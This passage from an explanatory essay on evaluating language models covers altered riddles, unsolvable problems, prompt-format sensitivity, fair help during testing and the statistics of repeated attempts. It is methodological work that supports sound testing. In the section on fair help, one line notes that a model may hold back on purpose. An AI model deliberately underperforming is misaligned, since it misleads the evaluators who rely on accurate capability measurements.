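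The ARC-AGI-3 scores above come from games that the foundation does not publish, so a model is unlikely to have earned its score by recalling particular solutions. But the foundation has released other games in the same format to the public. A developer could train a model on those, or on thousands of imitations, and the model would learn general habits such as trying each action once and watching what moves. The published results don't establish whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each unpublished game, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar situation of a different kind.

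If testers generate problems at random after a model's release, with a program like the one Shelat and colleagues used, the model is almost certainly not recalling those exact problems. But a developer can use the same program to produce practice material.

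## Familiar-looking questions with a different answer

A tester can take a well-known question, keep its wording almost intact and change the one detail that decides the answer. A model that responds to the question as written will then give a different answer from one that recalls the original. This test differs from changing only the numbers, which leaves the method the same, and from a counterfactual task, which includes a statement of its new rule.

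In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The puzzle is how this is possible, and the answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In an altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no such explanation because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still explains the dates by the horse's name has given the answer to the original riddle instead of the altered one.

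Added difficulty spoiled many of the earlier comparisons, but it can't explain a lower score here because the altered question is easier than the original. The tester also knows in advance which wrong answer a system would give if it relied on recall, just as Pfungst knew when the horse would stop tapping.

### Thirty riddles and their altered twins

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can be four people.

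Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving 5,400 responses. Each request contained one question and asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked the answers and recorded whether each one treated the question as a trick. Its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. One hundred adults also each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

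The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had treated the question as a trick.

| Model | Real riddles it could complete almost word for word | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
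| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The first column of figures comes from a recall check. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered twin were 24% lower. This is the best evidence in the study because the analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between riddles and in overall accuracy between models, so a general habit of looking for tricks would not easily explain the result.

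But a model can remember a riddle without repeating its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro could complete as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered ones and Opus only 35%. The study doesn't establish why. Fascendini and colleagues say all nine models ran without extended thinking, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen, whose long responses kept timing out. The others ran at their default settings. If Gemini's default included hidden reasoning, that could account for part of its lead.

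The comparison with people is also less equal than it looks. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who already knew a riddle, which affected only 8 of 600 responses, so hardly any of the people had a remembered answer to mislead them. Participants also saw real and altered riddles in the same sitting. Someone who has just been asked how ten peaches become seven when three are taken away has reason to expect more questions without a trick, whereas the models received each question separately. The human scores show that most people can understand and answer the altered questions, but not how well someone who knew the originals by heart would do. People can fall for lures of this kind. For example, many who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

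### When the altered question has two good answers

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each question, but found that some questions have several. In their version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A horse named Sunday also fits those facts, though it isn't needed to explain them. The scores above come from permissive scoring, which accepts such answers. Under strict scoring, which accepts only the planned answer, people's score on the real riddles drops from 50.5% to 36.7%. All nine models still do worse on the altered riddles, so the main result doesn't depend on the scoring method.

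Even the permissive answer key is narrow in places. For one altered riddle about when Christmas ends, the only accepted answer is 25 December, although some traditions count twelve days of Christmas.

A less obvious problem is that many of the questions end with "How is that possible?", which implies that something needs explaining. It is odd to ask how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board, so it is reasonable to suspect a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that riddle-like questions usually do have one, and that looking for it may be rational. They reply that a model doing this still isn't judging what the particular question requires. They are right about the altered riddles, but the same habit would do little harm with ordinary questions, which seldom look like riddles. The scores are therefore better evidence of how these models treat well-known wording than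 of how often they misread everyday requests.

### Did the model take the change for a mistake?

A model may also detect the changed detail, treat it as the user's mistake, and answer the question the user probably meant. A helpful assistant should sometimes do this, preferably while pointing out the discrepancy. The models in the riddle study had little room to answer both versions because they were instructed to give one definitive answer.

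The simplest control is to tell the model that the wording is exact. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tried this with 158 pairs of short Chinese puzzles, mostly at primary-school level. In one pair, the solver must work out when two cars will meet if they set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. The researchers ran every puzzle with and without a statement that the problems contained no errors and that the model should take them literally.

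| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

For o1, the statement recovered 11 of the 56 points lost to the alteration. Averaged across all the models, it raised scores on the altered puzzles by about five points. Correcting supposed slips therefore seems to explain some of the failures but not most. Yan and colleagues also put five other altered puzzles and their solutions in the prompt, which should warn a model to read carefully. This raised o1's score to 43.9%, about half its score on the originals.

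As a side effect, the statement lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that models had often become too strict, for example by questioning the definition of "fair" instead of saying whether a game was fair. A tester should therefore add the statement to both versions of a question. Otherwise, a model that merely objects more often may appear to be reading more carefully.

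Another control is to read the chain of thought, which sometimes shows whether the model noticed the change. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits multiplies month by month, by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model considered the literal reading, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile and calculated the usual sequence. Another question stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the model treated this statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

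Both models failed even though they had read the changed detail. In the second case, it was also unreasonable to treat the change as a slip by the user, because nobody types "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident. Testers can therefore choose changes that are hard to mistake for slips, or state the change twice in different words.

Jang and colleagues also altered competition mathematics problems and compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size that doesn't produce long reasoning. The reasoning model solved 42.5% of the altered AIME problems, and the other model solved 45.8%. On altered problems from a second collection, MATH500, the scores were 34.8% and 40.9%. The margins of error overlap, so these results don't establish that training in long reasoning lowered accuracy on altered problems, but they show no benefit from it.

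Altered problems need careful checking before they are used in a test. A language model proposed 450 alterations of 90 AIME problems, but only 34 remained after the researchers removed those that were contradictory, had no solution or left the answer unchanged. Without these checks, a tester could easily blame a model's reasoning for errors caused by faulty questions.

None of these controls fully separates recall from a sensible guess about what the user meant. A better test would also make the same kind of change to equally simple but obscure questions. If the model answers those correctly and fails only when the original question is famous, ambiguity and carelessness are poor explanations for the failures. The recall check in the riddle study is a rough version of this test, since it compares riddles the model recalls well with those it recalls less well.

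### Monty Hall with the answer reversed

Riddles and children's puzzles depend heavily on how people use language. Probability puzzles are less open to this objection because their answers can be calculated. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three.

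Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, replaced the goats with sheep and made one of them the prize. The player can recognise this valuable sheep but the host can't. The host opens one of the other two doors, choosing at random between them if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. Before this, each of the three things was equally likely to be behind the player's door:

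- If it is the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one.
- If it is the car, the host had an even chance of revealing the ordinary sheep.
- If it is the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it.

The probability that the player already has the valuable sheep is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and the player should stay. Several models answered "switch", as in the original. This is the mistake that recall predicts, but a faulty calculation could produce it too, and Avena and colleagues don't report how many models made it. If wrong answers came from poor calculation alone, some should say that switching makes no difference, so the split between the two wrong answers would be informative.

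They also disguised other classic paradoxes while leaving the probabilities unchanged. Average accuracy fell by more than 20%, and models without chain of thought did worst. This result is more favourable to reasoning than the ones from 2025, and the models are newer, but the study has only 20 counterintuitive problems in all. Some of the stronger models also recognised the original puzzle through its disguise, which probably made the drop smaller.

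### A detail that changes nothing

A tester can also add a detail that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in 2024 with their GSM8K templates. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, but they still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted five and answered 185.

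Every model they tested scored lower with the extra clause than on the ordinary variants. GPT-4o's score fell by 31.8 points to 63.1%, and Gemma 2 27B's by 58.3 points to 30.0%. The two early reasoning models did better, but o1-mini's score still fell by 28.5 points to 66.0% and o1-preview's by 15.3 points to 77.4%. These results are too old to show how often a current model would make the same mistake.

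Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. The kiwi answers fit this well, but the wording of some other questions makes the mistake easy to make. In one, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the task is to find how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and 2 muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models excluded the donated food and answered $39. People who write word problems rarely include an irrelevant "if" clause, so a careful reader might well exclude the donated food too.

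Another question lists what Liam's school supplies cost and asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Ambiguous wording would not justify this answer, because even if the listed prices were last year's, Liam would have to pay more than $291 now.

If the models had merely assumed that every number was there for a reason, worked examples with similar irrelevant clauses should have corrected them. The researchers put eight such examples in the prompt, and Llama 3 8B did no better. This makes that explanation less likely for that model, but it is a small model and was weak at these problems generally. Testing people on the same questions would show how natural the misreadings are.

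### Questions with no answer

The changed detail can also make a question unanswerable. A model that only reproduces the form of a solution will still give an answer, because it can reproduce that form even when the premises make no sense.

Yan and colleagues' altered puzzles included 32 with no solution. OpenAI's o1 recognised this 13.8% of the time, GPT-4.5 13.1% and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. The researchers then told the models to take the wording literally and showed them one example of an unsolvable puzzle. GPT-4.5's score rose to 58.1%, so it could often find the flaw once warned that there might be one. DeepSeek-R1's score rose only to 11.3%. A low score without such a warning therefore doesn't show whether a model could find the flaw with one.

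*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the same skill on much harder mathematics. While collecting new problems from mathematicians, the team rejected some that contained contradictions, left out necessary assumptions or had more than one answer. They kept 99 of these to test whether models can recognise a flawed problem. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the flaw, so a definite answer is wrong, and so is a refusal that doesn't discuss the mathematics. Another 340 sound problems, most of them at graduate or research level, measure problem-solving ability.

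All eleven models ran with reasoning switched on. The table gives six of them, with scores averaged over three attempts per problem.

| Model | Hard problems solved | Flawed problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

No model averaged above 50% on the flawed problems. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between scores for solving problems and scores for spotting flaws was about 0.35, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. GLM-5 was among the worst at solving the hard problems and the best at recognising the flawed ones.

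GLM-5's results varied a good deal between attempts, which the average doesn't show. It recognised 73.7% of the flaws in at least one of its three attempts, so it could often find a flaw that it missed on another try. This skill is unreliable, but it is more than imitation. The average is the more relevant figure for a user who gets only one answer.

With more reasoning effort and a longer token limit, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of the hard problems at least once in three attempts, up from 18.5%. On the 99 flawed problems, the corresponding figure fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. With so few problems, that drop could be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement seen on the sound ones.

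The flawed problems can't measure this skill by themselves, because a model that called every problem flawed would score 100%. GLM-5 doesn't do that, since it solved 63% of a separate set of 702 easier problems. But a tester still needs to know how often a model rejects sound problems of the same kind as the flawed ones. The best way to find out would be to repair each flawed problem, for example by supplying the missing assumption, and test the model on both versions. A model that checks the premises should reject the flawed version and attempt the repaired one.

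## Changing the wording and format, and giving the model a fair chance

A model that can do a task should be able to do it however the question is worded or laid out. If its score drops when only the wording or format changes, it may have been relying on the original version. But the test may also be at fault. The new version may have kept the model from using an ability it has, or the grading program may have missed correct answers because they came in an unexpected form.

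### Changing one thing at a time

A tester could paraphrase the problem about James's letters, ask for the answer in a box instead of a sentence, offer four possible answers, tell the model that it is an expert mathematician, or ask it to explain its answer. Changing one of these at a time, on the same set of questions, shows which change affected the model's answers.

Offering choices changes the task most, because a model that can't solve the problem can still guess. If a model can solve a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, its score is

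$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can solve 60% of the problems would score about 70%, because it would guess a quarter of the rest correctly. Guessing alone would therefore explain a drop of 10 points when the tester removes the options. A larger drop suggests that the model was using the options, perhaps by checking each one against the question. That is a real skill, but usually an easier one than solving the problem without them.

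Paraphrasing tends to have a small effect on questions with definite answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), it lowered the scores of five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 20B, by about 1 to 5 percentage points on mathematics problems. A stated role can matter even less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models the admission test for American law schools with no special prompt, with an expert role and with a constrained answer format. The frontier models, all from 2025, scored 97–99% in every condition. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the study showed that any difference between conditions was smaller than 2 points. It found no significant difference for the small models either, but their results varied too much to rule one out.

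Because the questions stayed the same, a model that remembered the answers would also have been unaffected by the role. This stability is therefore not evidence against recall.

Asking a model for an explanation can lower its score. In *WordPolo* (2026), a game in which a model looks for a secret word using feedback on the meaning of its guesses, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 62% of games normally and 48% when it had to explain itself. Whatever the cause, the second figure evidently understates how well o4-mini can play.

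Some apparent effects of format are probably noise. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) had models calculate how electricity flows through a network. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with one format on the first 50 cases and with a different one on 100 new cases, so the first 50 alone would have suggested an advantage that may not be real.

The tester also has to check that the new wording still asks for the same thing. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how novel a model's ideas are by having it describe life on another planet. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the standard prompt, between 3.80 and 4.50 with four rewordings, and 6.57 with a fifth. There were only ten responses per wording, but Gemini 3.8 Flash also got its highest score with the fifth rewording. That version asks for an "organism", where others ask for a "creature". "Organism" also covers fungi and bacteria, so the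 models may have given stranger answers because the request was broader.

The change of meaning is easier to see in an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), where a problem leaves out a price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it could not work out the total in dollars. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The paper treats this as a failure to question an invented price, but the second question reads naturally as supplying the price, and on that reading $42 is correct.

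### How much formatting matters

In 2023, it seemed that formatting could make almost any published score unreliable. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for generating prompt layouts that differ only in details such as spacing, capital letters, the punctuation after "Answer" and the numbering of the options. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, mostly with open models such as Meta's LLaMA-2. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

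A different layout could change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in another. In most of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

These models are very old, and later work suggests that the scoring method caused much of the effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with twelve prompt templates. The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write an answer. Hua and colleagues also let the models write their answers and had another model compare these with the key. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's scores across the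 templates was 28 points with the conventional method and half a point with the new one. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently the templates order the models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The comparison let the models write freely and also used a more flexible marker, and both changes probably helped. Scores on mathematics problems, where the conventional marking program already recognises equivalent expressions, were stable with either method. This supports the view that rigid marking causes much of the instability elsewhere.

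Individual answers can change between templates even when the average score is stable. Human markers graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions under all twelve templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. The researchers had removed randomness from the model's choice of words, so the templates must have caused the changes. The questions were hard for such a small model, so for many of them it was probably about as likely to give one answer as another, and a trivial difference between templates could change which one it gave.

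Small models in particular remain sensitive to how a prompt is written. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger ones were steadier. On one test, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 18 points for one Gemma model and 37 for another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. A tester should therefore try several layouts and report the range, which can widen but not shrink as more layouts are added.

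Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong takes even less work and catches the most absurd cases. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a mathematics test whose instructions told models to present the result as a box containing the word ANSWER, and some models wrote that word in the box instead of their result. On four of the six models, the most accurate alternative prompt was called "oneshot", the usual name for a prompt that includes one worked example.

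### Defining a concept and using it

A more demanding variation keeps the concept but changes the task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, including the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and then to use them. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme. The researchers call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

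Their argument begins with exams for people. An examiner can infer from a few questions that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define it and write it incorrectly.

To make this precise, let an interpretation $f$ of a concept label every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

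$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

A person who answers the keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. A language model might have an interpretation outside $F_h$, answer the keystone correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. If so, exams that work for people are not valid tests of the model's understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then counted its mistakes in three tasks:

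| Task | Published potemkin rate | Actual share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers because a coin toss would be wrong half the time, and the researchers wanted 1 to mean chance. A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves the figures for all three tasks. But Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification values, so the post gives the other two error rates as half their actual size.

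The post's main objection is stronger: a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, because students memorise definitions they can't apply. Psychologists have long treated knowing that and knowing how as separate. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) summarises a 1983 theory by John Anderson in which people turn stated knowledge into skill through practice. (It goes on to claim that training on text can't provide that practice, which overlooks reasoning models, whose training consists partly of attempting problems.)

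Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They made the keystone harder by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. They measured later performance by whether the model answered ten further questions. If it had to get all ten right, the measure is very strict, because a model with 90% accuracy would succeed only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time.

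The study also has no human scores for the three tasks, so its claim that GPT-4o's mixture of answers is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give" rests on examples that look easy. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would still write one badly.

Several of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. One prompt asks for an example that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". Another asks for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs. A model that knows what Pareto optimality is can still fail the second task through poor arithmetic. The psychology questions ask whether a Reddit post shows a given bias. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the correct answer was the majority verdict of three experts.

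The results do support the narrower conclusion that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it could apply the concept. This conclusion doesn't depend on a comparison with people. The claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person does remains unproven.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model write an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. The reported scores are again doubled; the actual rates of disagreement were 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. The researchers take disagreement as a sign that a model represents the same concept in conflicting ways. It could also mean that the model wrote a bad example and then correctly judged it to be bad. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the example or the judgement was wrong.

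### When the ability is there but the answer is wrong

Potemkins are successes that overstate a model's ability, but failures can also mislead, when an obstacle hides an ability the model has. Millière and Rathkopf call such obstacles auxiliary factors. One is a shortage of computation, which they illustrate with an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

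Asking a model a question can also understate its ability, as it did in Hu and Frank's test of grammatical agreement. A year earlier, Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had compared the same two methods, reading the probabilities and asking, on six models. Their tasks covered word prediction, grammar, and the plausibility of events. Reading the probabilities generally gave similar or better results, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

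Hua and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from written answers than from probabilities, but the two papers deal with different kinds of probability. Hu and Levy measured the probability the model gave to a natural sentence, which is what its first stage of training rewards. The scorers Hua and colleagues criticise measure the probability it gives to one of several listed options right after a question, though a model trained for conversation might have begun with "The answer is". In both cases, the method closer to what the model had learned to do worked better. Developers of closed models often withhold the probabilities, which leaves testers with only the written answers.

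A model may even be able to state the right method and still not use it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* tested several models from early 2025 on a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves when a solver needed only 15. Claude was then asked how to solve such a puzzle in general. It named a suitable search algorithm, and when it received the actual puzzle in the next message, it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

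The general question may have prompted Claude to use a method it already knew, but in the second conversation it also ran code. There are only

$$\frac{9!}{3!} = 60{,}480$$

ways to arrange the pieces, so a computer can search them all almost instantly. To find out which difference mattered, the tester would give the puzzle in four conditions, with and without the general question and with and without code, several times each.

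A model that can state a principle may still be unable to act on it, even with a little encouragement. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a classic economic problem in which competing firms choose where to locate. In the baseline condition, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right strategy in 29.6% of cases and applied it in none.

*DistressBench* (2026) faced the same difficulty with replies to people in crisis, because a reply that omits something useful reads the same whether the model couldn't include it or chose not to. The researchers therefore questioned the models about their own replies. Most of the credit the models lost was on criteria they applied correctly when told about them. Yet when the researchers gave a model back its own account of what was missing, its reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time, so knowing what a good reply needs was often not enough to produce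 one.

### How much help is fair

Help meant to elicit a capability can do the task for the model. For each common kind of help, the table lists a suggested control that keeps the form of the help but removes the content relevant to the task.

| Help | Obstacle it can remove | How it can supply the ability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thinking time | No room for intermediate steps | Seldom does, since the model writes the steps itself | Equally long output that does no work on the problem |
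| Worked examples | Unfamiliar format or unclear instructions | They teach the method | Examples of another task in the same layout |
| Tools | Slips in counting or arithmetic | The tool does the work or finds the answer | A tool that works the same way but can't do the part under test |
| Several attempts | Occasional slips | The scorer picks out a lucky guess | The same number of random guesses |
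| Light fine-tuning (a little further training) | Habits of format, or reluctance to answer | The training teaches the task | The same amount of training on a different task in the same format |

A model may also hold back on purpose, and extra time or examples need not change that.

Help is never fair if it depends on the answer to the particular question. The questioner's unconscious head movements, which told the horse Clever Hans when to stop tapping, were help of this kind. So is asking a model "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers. Help that is the same for every question may be fair, depending on the claim being tested. A page explaining how to carry in base 9 is fair if the claim is that the model can follow a stated procedure, but not if the claim is that it can work out the procedure alone.

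The sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%, and a control would help explain why. A tester could replace them with sixteen base-10 sums in the same layout. If the score still rose to about 85%, the layout or the instructions had been the obstacle. If it stayed near 39%, the base-9 content made the difference, but the examples might have either reminded GPT-4 of a procedure it already had or taught it a new one. The tester could then try sixteen examples of an equally complicated procedure invented for the test. If those worked just as well, sixteen examples are enough to teach such a procedure, so the base-9 gain is no evidence that GPT-4 already had the base-9 one.

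The most disputed question is whether the model should be given tools. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over analogies between strings of letters, such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a reordered alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the reordered version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. An interpreter that only reports the position of each letter is fair here, because the model still has to find the relation between the strings. If the model could run any program, it could search for the relation by trying many rules. Success would then be good evidence that it can solve these puzzles with a computer, but weaker evidence that it can reason by analogy.

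Extra help doesn't always matter. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved between 34 and 37 of 45 programming tasks in each of four setups: with its usual tools, without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a version of the software a year older. A test of 45 tasks could miss a difference of several points, but these differences were much smaller than the gap between the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. How much a model depends on its harness therefore has to be measured for each kind of task.

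### One success in fifty attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in fifty attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The same model can therefore score 5% in one report and 92% in another. The 5% matters to someone who will rely on a single answer, while the 92% matters to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests, and to anyone worried about a dangerous ability that only has to work once.

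The calculation applies to a single problem. A model that averages 5% over many problems may always solve one in twenty of them and never solve the rest, in which case its score after fifty attempts would still be 5%. Real models fall between this case and one where every problem is equally hard. GLM-5 recognised flawed mathematics problems 49.5% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have caught 87% of them at least once in three attempts. It actually caught 73.7%, so some flaws must have been much harder for it than others.

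One success is strong evidence of ability when the answer is practically impossible to guess, the marking is sound and the model had no access to the solution. If a model finds the two large prime factors of a 60-digit number, it doesn't matter how often it failed before. On a question with four options, a random guesser will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. For most tasks, which lie between these cases, the tester has to estimate how often a system without the ability would succeed, then multiply that rate by the number of attempts. If guessing works once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 5%.

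The tester can also repeat the experiment. One success in fifty attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, so the tester can't infer much about reliability from it. Another fifty attempts should produce two or three more successes if the true rate is 5%, and probably none if the first success was a fluke. Fifty straight failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail all fifty about 8% of the time.

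### Comparing a model with people

Comparing models with people is only informative if both get a fair chance. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison that was unfair to the models. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

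Similar mismatches are easy to overlook. In the potemkin study, the psychologists who labelled the Reddit posts were shown a definition of each bias, but the question quoted for the models gives only its name. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to give the definition to both or to neither. The same goes for scratch paper, the chance to ask what a question means, and a reason to try hard, which for people is usually pay.

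Equal time is harder to define, because a model can write thousands of words in the minute a person needs to read the question. Instead of setting the same time limit for both, it is better to test people at several time limits and the model at several token limits, and see where raising the limit stops helping. A test that cuts off a model's thinking or output before that point measures the limit along with the ability. Some models in the riddle study may have had their thinking cut off this way.

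Practice can't be fully equal either. A few examples at the start can give a model and a person equal instructions, but the model may have seen thousands of similar problems in training and the person none. Recruiting people with different amounts of experience helps, because a single human average would hide a case where a model matches beginners but falls well short of people who have had a week's practice.

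## Making the task longer

A child who can add three-digit numbers column by column can also add thirty-digit numbers, but one who has only memorised short sums can't. A tester can check for the same difference in a language model by keeping a task's rules and wording the same, making the task longer in stages, and measuring how the score declines.

The decline is hard to interpret because a system that follows the right procedure but makes an error once in a hundred steps can also fall from good scores to zero over a small range of task sizes. Much of the argument over the best-known experiment of this kind is about whether this happened.

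### Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The usual method reduces the puzzle to a smaller one of the same kind:

1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
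3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it.

If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution but doesn't change the method, and a short program can check every move.

### Apple's experiment

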